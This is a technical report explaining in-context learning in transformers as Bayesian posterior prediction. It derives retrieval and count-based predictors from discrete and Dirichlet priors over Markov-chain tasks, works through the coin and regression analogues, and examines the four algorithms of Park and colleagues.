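# In-context learning as Bayesian averaging: priors over training tasks and continuous priors over task parameters

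## In-context learning and prediction with a prior

In-context learning is a trained model's use of its prompt to improve its predictions without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anything the model learns from a prompt exists only in the intermediate values that the network computes while processing it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a similar definition, in which a fixed predictor takes some examples and a query and adapts its answer to the examples without any change of parameters. Most of the research concerns transformers, the neural network architecture behind today's large language models.

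*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example prompt with two complete sentences, "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by the fragment "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave its highest probability to "Polish". The prompt contains no instruction to give a nationality. On its own, the fragment could continue with "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw", and only the two sentences before it make a nationality more likely.

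In the synthetic sequence A B B C A B C A B B C A, B has followed all three earlier A's, so B is a good guess for the next letter. A model can predict it without having seen the sequence before. Because the experimenter wrote the process that generates the sequence, they can compute the ideal forecast exactly. Nobody can compute the ideal forecast after "Marie Curie was", because nobody can write down the process that generated GPT-3's training text.

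The usual process is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current symbol. With k symbols, a k × k table of probabilities describes the chain completely. This table is the transition matrix. A matrix that could plausibly have produced the sequence above is:

| Current symbol | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
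| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each row sums to one. Each such matrix is a *task*, the hidden thing that stays fixed throughout the sequence and that the context gives evidence about. Other examples of tasks are "give the person's nationality" in the Curie prompt and the bias of a coin.

### The two-stage experiment

A transformer that predicts well on sequences like these might have recognised a chain that appeared many times in its training data, or it might have estimated the transition probabilities from the context. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to control which tasks the model is trained on.

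Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, do this in two stages. They first draw a fixed list of N transition matrices at random from a task distribution, with each row drawn from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over probability vectors). They then generate new training sequences at every step, each by picking a matrix from this list and running its chain for 512 symbols. They also set the probability of picking each matrix at random, so the probabilities are unequal, but they report that the exact values made no interesting difference.

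The chains have ten symbols, the standard network is a two-layer transformer, and N runs from 4 to 2,048 in powers of two. Training takes about 108,000 steps of 128 sequences each, or nearly 14 million sequences in total. Even at N = 2,048, the list of matrices is finite, and the network trains on an average of about 6,700 sequences from each one.

The test then uses listed chains, which come from the N training matrices, and novel chains, which come from new matrices drawn from the same task distribution and not used in training. For each test matrix, Park and colleagues generate contexts of 400 symbols ending in each of the ten symbols and combine the network's ten forecasts into an estimated transition matrix. They compare this estimate with the true matrix and average over 30 repetitions.

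The number N controls the diversity of the training tasks. Park and colleagues took this idea from earlier experiments on linear regression, where the task is a vector of regression weights. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) draws new parameters for every training sequence instead of using a list, so a task repeats only by coincidence. The two designs can use the same architecture and the same family of chains, and their training sequences can look alike, but they have different ideal predictors.

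### Averaging over tasks

A context almost never determines which task produced it. Zhao notes that when a prompt consists of input-output pairs, many rules fit all the pairs shown but disagree on the query, so any answer depends on both the prompt and an assumption about which rules are likely. Bayesian prediction makes that assumption explicit as a prior.

Here θ is a task and x₁, …, x_t is a context of length t. The *prior* p(θ) is the probability of each task before any symbols are seen. The *likelihood* p(x₁…x_t | θ) is the probability that task θ would produce this context. Given the first symbol, the matrix in the table assigns the twelve-symbol sequence a likelihood of 0.8⁶ × 0.4² × 0.5³, or about 0.0052. A matrix with 1/3 in every cell assigns it (1/3)¹¹, which is about 930 times smaller. The *posterior* is the probability of each task given the context, and it is proportional to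 the prior times the likelihood. If those two matrices were the only candidates and equally probable beforehand, the matrix in the table would have a posterior probability of 0.999.

To forecast the next symbol, take every task's forecast and average them with the posterior probabilities as weights. This average is the *posterior predictive*:

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\int p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t},\theta)\;p(\theta\mid x_{1:t})\,d\theta ,\qquad p(\theta\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{p(x_{1:t}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(x_{1:t}\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'} .$$

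In the two-candidate case, the integral is a sum of two terms, and the probability of B is 0.999 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 1/3, just under 0.8. With other priors, the formula is the same, but the integral ranges over every possible transition matrix.

There is a second way to write it, which Feder and Urbanke use and which I think deserves more attention than it gets.

 The denominator on the right is the overall probability of the context when someone draws a task from the prior and then a sequence from the task. The posterior predictive is the ratio of two such probabilities, that of the context followed by the new symbol and that of the context alone:

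$$p(x_{t+1}=b\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{p(x_{1:t}\,b)}{p(x_{1:t})} .$$

The posterior predictive probability of b is the share of all sequences beginning this way that continue with b. This quantity is defined without reference to tasks, so a network can produce it without representing anything like a probability for each task. Feder and Urbanke therefore warn that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

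### Why log loss leads to the posterior predictive

Transformers of this kind train on next-symbol log loss. If the network gives probability q(b) to the symbol that actually comes, it pays −log q(b): nothing for a certain and correct forecast, and an infinite amount for a symbol it had given probability zero. The cost of using the wrong distribution is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), the average extra log loss paid for predicting with q when p is true:

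$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_b p(b)\,\log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)} .$$

The extra loss is never negative, because ln u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, and it is zero only when q equals p. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. If a coin comes up 1 with probability 0.8 and the forecast is 2/3, the extra loss is 0.063 bits per toss.

The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping them in the coin example gives 0.070 bits. Park and colleagues put the network's forecast first and the true matrix second, so their KL figures measure how far the network is from the truth, but they are not extra log loss as defined here.

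The optimality argument now takes two lines. Let tasks come from a prior and sequences from the tasks, and let p(· | x₁…x_t) be the resulting posterior predictive. By the ratio above, it is the true distribution of the next symbol for anyone who sees only the context. So the expected loss of any predictor q is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x_{1:t}}\Big[\sum_b p(b\mid x_{1:t})\,\big(-\log q(b\mid x_{1:t})\big)\Big]$$

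$$=\mathbb{E}_{x_{1:t}}\big[H(p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t}))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x_{1:t}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})\big)\big] .$$

H is the entropy, the loss that remains even for a perfect forecast. Only the KL term depends on q, and it is zero only when q matches the posterior predictive. Bayesian prediction is therefore the optimum of training on log loss, even though the training code never uses Bayes' rule.

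The prior in this argument is the one that generated the training sequences, which may differ from the one the experimenter has in mind. Park and colleagues drew N matrices from a Dirichlet distribution, then generated the training sequences from that list. The optimal predictor therefore averages over the list, whether N is 4 or 2,048. A network that ignored the list and estimated every chain from scratch would do better on novel chains but would have a higher training loss. Feder and Urbanke's design uses new parameters for every sequence, so the optimal predictor averages over the whole task distribution.

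An actual network may differ from this optimum for two reasons. First, the network may be unable to represent the posterior predictive, or training may fail to find it. Second, the KL term weights each context by its probability, so training barely constrains predictions on contexts that hardly ever occur in it. Suppose a network is trained only on coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8, then tested on a fair coin. In 256 tosses, a fair coin almost always gives between 40% and 60% ones, but the training coins give such a sequence less than once in 400 billion. The posterior predictive still has a definite value there, but the network could predict something quite different with no measurable increase in training loss, so log loss alone doesn't determine what a network does with a novel task.

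### Two origins

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. They wanted to explain why a model trained only on ordinary documents can use a prompt made of examples. In their account, each document has a hidden "concept", such as the format of a short biography, which gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The concept sets the parameters of a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose unseen states emit the visible words. A model has to infer a document's concept to continue the document well, and the same inference works on a prompt.

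The difficulty is that prompts differ from training documents, since biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits its training distribution exactly, so the question becomes one about conditional probabilities. They then compare the true concept with each rival. If the evidence against a rival in each example, measured in KL divergence, exceeds the error from the unnatural joins between examples, the rival's posterior weight shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Prediction then becomes optimal in the limit. They also trained transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of recurrent network) on a small synthetic dataset of this type, and both learned in context.

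Xie and colleagues' theorem requires concepts to be clearly distinct, as they can be in a discrete set. In a continuous family, some other concepts are arbitrarily close to the true one. For that case they prove a weaker result, that the expected error falls as the individual examples get longer. They also assume that the prompt's concept belongs to the family the model trained on.

In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) started instead with a prior and sought its posterior predictive, which is usually too hard to compute. They sampled artificial datasets from the prior, hid some of the labels, and trained a transformer to predict them from the rest of the data. The method only requires sampling from the prior and never represents the posterior itself. Their proof that log loss leads to the posterior predictive is essentially the argument above,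 and it assumes that the network can represent the answer.

They tested it on Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions. When the settings of the process are fixed, the exact predictive distribution has a formula, and the network's forecasts were almost indistinguishable from it. No formula exists when the settings are unknown, but the network came closer to the true predictive distribution than two standard approximations did, and ran more than 200 times faster than either. Feder and Urbanke later measured the gap between network and exact predictions on symbol sequences, and found it was below 0.01 bits per token for their largest models.

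Müller and colleagues could choose their prior, but in the two-stage experiment the training list fixes it. Four coin tosses show how the prior affects prediction. Suppose the tosses are 1, 1, 0, 1. Under a prior that allows only the biases 0.2 and 0.8, with equal probability, the predicted probability of another 1 is 0.765. Under a prior spread evenly over all biases, it is 0.667. If the coin's true bias is 0.8, the expected log loss on the next toss is 0.005 bits above the minimum with the two-bias prior and 0.063 bits above it with the even prior. If the coin is fair, the even prior does better, with an excess loss of 0.085 bits compared with 0.237 for the two-bias prior.

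Park and colleagues call the two approaches retrieval and inference, and say both are Bayesian. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) calls them the memorizing and the generalizing predictor, and likewise gives the first a discrete prior over the training tasks and the second a continuous one.

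## Retrieval and inference derived from one formula

Park and colleagues describe retrieval and inference as "akin to" Bayesian averaging, with a discrete prior over the training chains for retrieval and a continuous Dirichlet prior for inference. A footnote makes the stronger claim that "both approaches are in fact Bayesian inference protocols", with priors that do or do not depend on the training chains. Substituting each prior into the posterior predictive reproduces the paper's formulas for two of its four algorithms; a third is a limiting case, and the fourth does not match.

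Both derivations start from the likelihood of a Markov chain. Write θ_ij for the probability that symbol j follows symbol i, and n_ij for the number of times j follows i in the context. Given the first symbol, the likelihood is a product of transition probabilities, and equal factors can be grouped:

$$p(x_2,\dots,x_t\mid x_1,\theta)=\prod_{s=2}^{t}\theta_{x_{s-1}x_s}=\prod_{i,j}\theta_{ij}^{\,n_{ij}} .$$

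In the sequence A B B C A B C A B B C A, B follows A three times, B follows B twice, C follows B three times and A follows C three times. Both predictors use only these counts and the last symbol of the context.

### A finite list as the prior

The discrete prior gives probability p_m to the listed matrix T_m, for m from 1 to N, and zero to every other matrix. The integral in the posterior predictive then has only N places where anything contributes, so it becomes a sum. If the context ends in symbol i,

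$$p(x_{t+1}=j\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{N}p_m\,L_m\,T_m[i,j]}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}p_m\,L_m},\qquad L_m=\prod_{a,b}T_m[a,b]^{\,n_{ab}} .$$

This is the retrieval formula of Park and colleagues, who write a proportionality sign in place of the denominator. Because the denominator is the same for every j, one can compute the numerator for each of the k symbols and rescale the results to sum to one. Row i of each listed chain's matrix gives that chain's forecast, and the average weights each forecast by the chain's prior probability times its likelihood.

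To evaluate the formula, one needs the whole list. With ten symbols and N = 2,048, that is 204,800 transition probabilities.

### A uniform prior over matrices

The Dirichlet distribution from which Park and colleagues draw each row has all k parameters equal to 1. Its density is constant, so no probability vector is favoured over another. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026), which repeats their Markov set-up, calls this distribution the population prior and calls the distribution over the N sampled matrices the empirical training prior. Both are priors on the same space of k × k transition matrices. For ten symbols that space has 90 dimensions, since each of the ten rows has nine free entries. (Park and colleagues' appendix calls it infinite-dimensional, which is a slip: it contains infinitely many matrices.)

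The rows are independent under the population prior, and the likelihood is a product with one factor for each row. The posterior therefore splits by row as well, and a forecast after symbol i involves only row i. Let n_i be the number of transitions out of i, the sum of n_ij over j. The one integral needed is a standard one over all probability vectors with k entries:

$$\int\prod_{j=1}^{k}\theta_{ij}^{\,n_{ij}}\,d\theta_i=\frac{\prod_{j}n_{ij}!}{(n_i+k-1)!} .$$

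The quickest route from here uses the posterior predictive as a ratio, the probability of the context followed by j over the probability of the context alone. One more transition from i to j raises n_ij and n_i by one. Every other factorial cancels, and so does the constant that normalises the prior:

$$p(x_{t+1}=j\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{(n_{ij}+1)!}{n_{ij}!}\cdot\frac{(n_i+k-1)!}{(n_i+k)!}=\frac{1+n_{ij}}{k+n_i} .$$

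This is the count formula that Park and colleagues give for inference, and it uses no entries from the training matrices. For the twelve-symbol sequence, which ends in A, it gives B a probability of (1 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 0.67, and A and C 1/6 each.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula another way. It uses a Dirichlet prior with parameters α₁, …, α_k, which is conjugate, meaning that multiplying it by the likelihood gives another Dirichlet distribution, here with parameters α_j + n_ij. The forecast is the mean of the new distribution, (n_ij + α_j)/(n_i + Σα), and setting every α to 1 gives the count formula. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) extends the result to chains in which the next symbol depends on several previous symbols. The counts then refer to blocks of preceding symbols, but α is added in the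 same way. The α values are the pseudo-counts, and their meaning depends on what the Dirichlet prior is taken to represent.

### The first symbol

Both derivations took the first symbol as given, which is harmless if its distribution doesn't depend on the matrix. But Park and colleagues draw it from the chain's stationary distribution, the long-run share of each symbol, so a sequence that starts with A is slight evidence for chains that visit A often.

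The product printed in the paper starts one step too early, with a transition into the first symbol from a symbol that doesn't exist, so the paper leaves this factor undefined. For retrieval, we can correct this by multiplying each L_m by the stationary probability of the first symbol under chain m. The correction has little effect. For example, suppose the list contains two equally likely matrices, the one in the first table of this report and the one with 1/3 in every cell. After the twelve-symbol sequence, the correction lowers the odds in favour of the first matrix from 929:1 to 813:1 and changes the forecast for B by less than 0.0001.

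For inference, the correction removes the closed form, because the stationary distribution depends on every row of the matrix and so couples the rows. Edelman and colleagues note this and add that the difference becomes negligible as the context grows, but it matters at the start. With two symbols and a context of a single A, the count formula gives A and B 1/2 each. Averaging over all two-symbol chains with the stationary first symbol included gives B a probability of (4/3)(1 − ln 2), or about 0.41. From here on, "exact" means exact given the first symbol.

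### Two coins

A coin is simpler than a chain because its tosses are independent, so there is only one row to estimate. For the earlier context of three heads and one tail, the forecast for heads was 0.765 with two equally likely biases, 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.667 with a uniform prior. The two formulas give these numbers as follows.

Under the bias 0.8, the likelihood is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024. Under 0.2, it is 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064, which is 16 times smaller. The posterior is therefore 16/17 on 0.8 and 1/17 on 0.2, and retrieval forecasts heads with probability

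$$\tfrac{16}{17}\times 0.8+\tfrac{1}{17}\times 0.2=\tfrac{13}{17}\approx 0.765 .$$

Under a uniform prior on the bias, three heads and a tail in a particular order have probability 3! 1!/5!, or 1/20. The same tosses followed by another head have probability 4! 1!/6!, or 1/30. The ratio is 2/3, which matches the count formula, (1 + 3)/(2 + 4). We can check the 1/20 by counting orders. Three heads and a tail can come in four orders, so the probability of three heads in four tosses is 4/20, or 1/5. The same calculation gives 1/5 for zero, one, two and four heads, so the five probabilities sum to 1. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) proves that, for any number of symbols, every possible set of counts is equally probable under the uniform prior.

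In retrieval, each head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so the forecast depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. It always stays between 0.2 and 0.8. The count formula depends on both numbers, and its forecast can get arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 if the context is long enough and nearly all tails or all heads. Which forecast is better for a coin that isn't listed depends on the coin and the length of the context.

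*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* uses a version of this example with more than two outcomes. Each task is an urn with several types of ball, and the model sees balls drawn with replacement. The memorizing predictor is the two-coin calculation with N urns in place of the two coins. The generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each type and should then divide by the sequence length plus the number of types. The appendix prints the denominator as the sequence length alone, which would make the predicted probabilities sum to 1.06 with eight types and 128 draws.

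### The same pair for noisy linear regression

The same substitution gives two well-known estimators in linear regression. In Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, a task is a vector w of D regression weights. The context holds pairs (x, y) in which y is wᵀx plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the network has to predict y for a new x. Training minimises squared error instead of log loss. The forecast with the least expected squared error is the mean of the posterior predictive, so only that mean matters here, and it equals ŵᵀx, where ŵ is the posterior mean of w. Stack the inputs seen so far in a matrix X and the targets in a vector y. Then

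$$\hat w=\frac{\int w\;p(w)\,e^{-\|y-Xw\|^2/2\sigma^2}\,dw}{\int p(w)\,e^{-\|y-Xw\|^2/2\sigma^2}\,dw} .$$

Put in a prior that gives probability 1/N to each of the listed vectors w₁, …, w_N. The integrals become sums:

$$\hat w_{\text{retrieval}}=\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{e^{-\|y-Xw_m\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}e^{-\|y-Xw_l\|^2/2\sigma^2}}\;w_m .$$

The fraction is a softmax, the exponential of one score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. A listed vector's score is minus its squared error on the context, divided by 2σ². Raventós and colleagues call this estimator dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error.

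Now put in a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1 for each weight, which is the distribution from which they draw the listed vectors. The exponent of prior times likelihood is

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big(\|y-Xw\|^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2\Big) .$$

It is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian as well, and its mean is the w that minimises the bracket. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat w_{\text{inference}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

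This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. In ordinary use, the analyst has to choose the size of the penalty. Here the prior and the noise fix it at σ², or at σ²/τ² if the weights have prior variance τ². As Zhao puts it, a model trained on many such tasks can learn how much to trust the examples as well as how to fit them. The penalty pulls the estimate toward zero only because the prior has mean zero. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the formula for a Gaussian prior with any mean μ and covariance Σ,

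$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}(X^\top y+\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}\mu) ,$$

and with an empty context this is just μ.

The two estimates can differ substantially, even in one dimension. Suppose the listed weights are −1 and 1, and the context is the single pair x = 1, y = 0.5. Let σ² be 0.25, the value Raventós and colleagues use in most of their experiments. The squared errors are 2.25 for −1 and 0.25 for 1, so the odds in favour of 1 are e⁴, about 55 to 1, and the retrieval estimate is 0.96. Ridge regression gives 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. For a new input x = 2, retrieval predicts 1.93 and ridge regression predicts 0.80.

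*You Don't Need Feature Learning* points out that both estimators depend on the context only through XᵀX and Xᵀy, because the sum of the squared targets cancels from the softmax. These two quantities have the same role as transition counts for a Markov chain. For dice, regression and Markov chains, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) keeps the likelihood, replaces the prior on the finite list with the prior that generated the list, and obtains a closed form in a simple summary of the context. The two predictors in each pair therefore have the same information available from the context and differ only in what they do with it.

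Raventós and colleagues use "non-Bayesian" in their title to mean non-Bayesian with respect to the list of training tasks. A network that behaves like ridge regression after training on a finite list departs from the posterior predictive for that list. This is consistent with the account above, because ridge regression is itself the Bayesian answer under a Gaussian prior, as their appendix derives.

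### The four algorithms of Park and colleagues

Park and colleagues have four algorithms because each one uses either retrieval or inference, and either bigram or unigram statistics from the context. Bigram statistics are the counts of adjacent pairs, the n_ij used so far. Unigram statistics are the counts of single symbols, n_j, which contain less information because they don't depend on the order of the symbols.

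Bigram retrieval and bigram inference are the two formulas derived above. Unigram inference forecasts each symbol with its frequency in the context:

$$p(x_{t+1}=j\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{n_j}{t} .$$

Unigram retrieval keeps the sum over listed chains but replaces the likelihood L_m with

$$L^{U}_m=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\pi_m[x_s] ,$$

where π_m is the stationary distribution of chain m. The twelve-symbol sequence and the two-matrix list from above give four different probabilities that B comes next:

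| Algorithm | Forecast for B | Is it a posterior predictive for Markov chains? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.80 | Yes, under the prior on the list |
| Bigram inference | 0.67 | Yes, under the uniform Dirichlet prior |
| Unigram retrieval | 0.59 | No |
| Unigram inference | 0.42 | Only as a limit |

**Unigram inference.** Independent draws are a special case of a Markov chain whose matrix rows are all identical. If the prior allows only such matrices and draws the common row from a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to α, the posterior predictive probability of state j is (n_j + α)/(t + kα), by the argument already given for a single row. As α shrinks to zero, this tends to n_j/t, so unigram inference is a limit of Bayesian predictors.

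The formula n_j/t is the limit of Bayesian predictors as α goes to 0, but no prior produces it. For very small α, the Dirichlet distribution puts nearly all its probability on rows where one symbol has probability close to 1. In the limit, a context with two different symbols has probability zero, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, although n_j/t still gives a number. In practice, the formula causes problems early in the context. After a single A, it gives A probability 1 for the next position, so the log loss is infinite if any other symbol follows.

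Park and colleagues recognise the problem in their appendix, where they say that both inference algorithms need the Dirichlet prior because otherwise some entries would be zero when the context is short. Yet only their bigram formula includes the added ones. Adding them to the unigram formula gives (n_j + 1)/(t + k), which is properly Bayesian and is the right predictor for the urns. It still has the wrong prior for Park and colleagues' chains, because they draw the rows of a matrix independently and identical rows have probability zero. Edelman and colleagues say the best unigram strategy for such chains would be to form a posterior over the stationary distribution. They add that the stationary distribution of a random chain has no simple analytical description, so there is no neat formula to replace n_j/t.

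Unigram retrieval has a more basic problem, which pseudo-counts can't fix. In Bayesian updating, the probability a task assigns to the next symbol is also the factor that multiplies the task's likelihood when that symbol arrives. Unigram retrieval uses two different probabilities instead. After symbol i, chain m forecasts symbol j with the transition probability T_m[i, j], but when j arrives, the chain's unnormalized weight is multiplied by the stationary probability π_m[j]. The weights are therefore computed as if the symbols in the context were drawn independently, even though the forecast depends on the last symbol.

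A theorem shows that no other prior on transition matrices leads to the same forecasts. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) calls a process Markov exchangeable if any two sequences with the same first symbol and the same transition counts have the same probability. Every average over Markov chains has this property, since the likelihood depends only on the first symbol and these counts. Conversely, Diaconis and Freedman proved that a Markov-exchangeable process that keeps returning to its symbols is an average over Markov chains under exactly one prior.

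The sequences A A B A and A B A A have the same first symbol and the same three transitions in a different order. Given the initial A, bigram retrieval with the two-matrix list assigns each sequence a probability of 0.0225. Multiplying the successive forecasts of unigram retrieval gives 0.0261 for A A B A and 0.0250 for A B A A. This difference shows that no prior on transition matrices has unigram retrieval as its posterior predictive.

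A coherent version weights the chains by their stationary distributions and also draws the next symbol from those distributions, which makes it the posterior predictive for independent draws from one of N listed distributions. Park and colleagues describe it in their appendix but leave it out of the main four because it added little to their account of trained networks. It is less expressive than unigram retrieval because it does not use the last symbol.

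The incoherent mixture also wastes evidence. For the two-matrix list, the bigram likelihood favours the tabled matrix by 929 to 1, but the unigram likelihood does so by only 1.2 to 1 because the two matrices have fairly similar stationary distributions. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds the same weakness with longer lists. It compares four predictors in a similar layout, which either memorize or generalize, using either single symbols or pairs. With 128 listed tasks, the memorizing predictor that uses pairs nears its best loss after about 100 symbols of context, while the one that uses single symbols needs about 1,000.

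### Why "akin to"

The hedge in the main text fits these results better than the footnote does. The sentence with "akin to" describes retrieval and inference before the paper splits each into a unigram and a bigram version, so it has to cover all four algorithms. Park and colleagues also call their retrieval "fuzzy", and in the appendix section on inference they put "Bayesian" in quotation marks and refer to a relaxed prior. They add there that the counts soon outweigh the prior as the context grows, so the estimate becomes effectively frequentist.

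The footnote contrasts priors that depend on the training chains with priors that don't. The Dirichlet prior doesn't depend on which N matrices were sampled, but it is the distribution they were sampled from. The appendix describes inference as having a memory of the distribution of matrices but not of the matrices themselves. The main text makes the stronger claim that the inference algorithms incorporate no information from the training dataset. That is true of unigram inference. In bigram inference, however, the ones in the numerator and the k in the denominator match the way Park and colleagues generated their chains. If they had drawn the rows from a different Dirichlet distribution, the optimal formula would contain different numbers.

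Even in the two exact cases, the formulas specify the forecasts but not the computation that produces them. Zhao describes in-context learning as amortized inference, in which training finds a good rule once and the network reuses it on each prompt.

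## What the Dirichlet prior represents

The count formula adds 1 to every transition count because the rows of the transition matrix come from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all equal 1. The added 1 could be interpreted as a description of how the experimenters generated their chains, a safeguard against predicting zero probability, or something a trained network has retained. In Park and colleagues' experiment, all three interpretations give the same formula.

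### The distribution and its parameters

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over probability vectors (θ₁, …, θ_k), whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. It has one positive parameter α_j for each outcome, and its density is

$$p(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k)\;\propto\;\prod_{j=1}^{k}\theta_j^{\,\alpha_j-1} .$$

The mean of entry j is α_j divided by the sum of all the parameters. If every parameter equals α, the distribution is symmetric, and each entry has mean 1/k. α then determines how far the vectors tend to lie from that mean.

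With two outcomes, the vector describes a coin's bias. At α = 1 the exponents are zero and the density is flat, so 20% of coins have a bias below 0.1 or above 0.9. At α = 1/2 the density rises without limit toward both ends, and 41% of coins fall in that range. At α = 2 the density peaks at a fair coin and falls to zero at the ends, and 5.6% of coins fall in that range.

For a row with ten outcomes the figures are:

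| α | Standard deviation of an entry | Chance that two draws from one row match | Forecast for a symbol unseen in 40 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.071 |

A flat density doesn't mean flat rows. At α = 1 the largest of the ten entries averages 0.29 and the smallest 0.01.

The prior is conjugate because the likelihood is also a product of powers of the θ_j. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so each α_j becomes α_j + n_j. The parameter α_j therefore has the same effect on the forecast as α_j earlier observations of outcome j, which is why it is called a pseudo-count. The flat prior on a ten-symbol row, for example, counts as ten observations, one of each symbol.

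### Two Dirichlet distributions in one experiment

Park and colleagues use two Dirichlet distributions and write α for the parameters of both. The first has k parameters, all equal to 1, and they draw each row of each transition matrix from it. The second has N parameters, all equal to 1, and they draw from it once to set how often each training chain is used. That single draw gives the probabilities p_m, which appear in the retrieval formula but not in the count formula.

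The chain frequencies are very uneven. With N = 2,048, the most common chain has on average about 8 times the mean frequency, and the rarest has 1/2,048 of it. Out of nearly 14 million training sequences, that comes to about 55,000 for the most common chain and 3 for the rarest. Yet the authors saw no interesting effect of the exact values, and the retrieval formula suggests why. The odds between those two chains start at about 17,000 to 1, or 14 bits. Each new symbol gives an average of 1.3 bits of evidence for the true chain over another randomly drawn one, so about eleven symbols cancel even this head start. (The formula assumes that the predictor knows every listed matrix, and a network can hardly have memorised one from three sequences.)

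The Dirichlet distribution over rows loses its influence much more slowly.

### Population, smoothing and memory

On the population reading, the Dirichlet distribution describes how the experimenters' code generated the tasks. The count formula is therefore the best possible forecast, on average, for new chains drawn by the same code.

The view of the prior as smoothing rests on Park and colleagues' point that, without smoothing, short contexts would give some transitions a predicted probability of zero. Transitions often remain unseen even after many visits to a state. If a row over ten symbols is drawn from the flat prior and visited 40 times, an average of 1.8 symbols have not yet appeared, and the chance that the next symbol is one of them is about 1 in 27. When that happens, a forecast based on raw frequencies has infinite log loss.

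Any positive pseudo-count prevents this, so the need for smoothing doesn't explain why the number should be 1, but the choice does affect the loss. After 40 visits to a row drawn from the flat prior, the correct pseudo-count of 1 gives an expected loss 0.121 bits above that of a predictor who knows the row. A pseudo-count of 0.5 adds only another 0.011 bits, while 0.1 adds 0.078, so choosing the number by habit adds little loss unless the number is very small.

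On the third reading, the trained network stores the task distribution but not the individual matrices. This would be very compact, because a symmetric Dirichlet distribution over rows of known length has one parameter, while a list of 2,048 ten-state matrices has 184,320 free entries.

Feder and Urbanke used coin flips to test whether a network has such a memory. They trained one two-layer transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and another on coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, then gave both the same new sequences from coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the network trained on two biases had a total loss 2.293 bits lower. On the same sequences, the gap between the exact Bayesian predictors for the two priors was 2.290 bits, so the two gaps agree to well within the standard error of 0.015. Each network had evidently kept the prior from its own training,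 even though the one trained on evenly spread biases had no list of tasks to memorise.

But that network was trained on a new bias with every sequence, so its training distribution was the same as the population. The two differ for a network trained on N listed chains, which under the memory reading must generalise from the list to the distribution behind it. The rows in the main experiments all come from the flat prior, so a network that had learned this distribution would make the same predictions as one that just added 1 to every count. Training a second network on rows drawn with parameters of 0.1 would distinguish these explanations, because a network that learns the distribution should then use pseudo-counts of 0.1.

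### How long the prior matters

The forecast for symbol j after symbol i is a weighted average of a uniform guess and the observed frequency:

$$\frac{1+n_{ij}}{k+n_i}=\frac{k}{k+n_i}\cdot\frac1k+\frac{n_i}{k+n_i}\cdot\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i} .$$

The prior's weight in the forecast is k/(k + n_i). Park and colleagues test on contexts of 400 symbols. With ten states, each state gets about 40 visits on average in a context of that length, so the prior's weight is 10/50, or one fifth. If a symbol has followed on 20 of the 40 visits, the count formula gives it a probability of 0.42 instead of its observed frequency of 0.5.

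If the states are visited equally often, n_i is about t/k, and the prior's weight after t symbols is k²/(k² + t). For ten states, this is 100/(100 + t). The weight falls to a half after 100 symbols and to 0.16 at the end of a 512-symbol training sequence, averaging about 0.35 over the sequence. It would take 9,900 symbols to fall to 1%.

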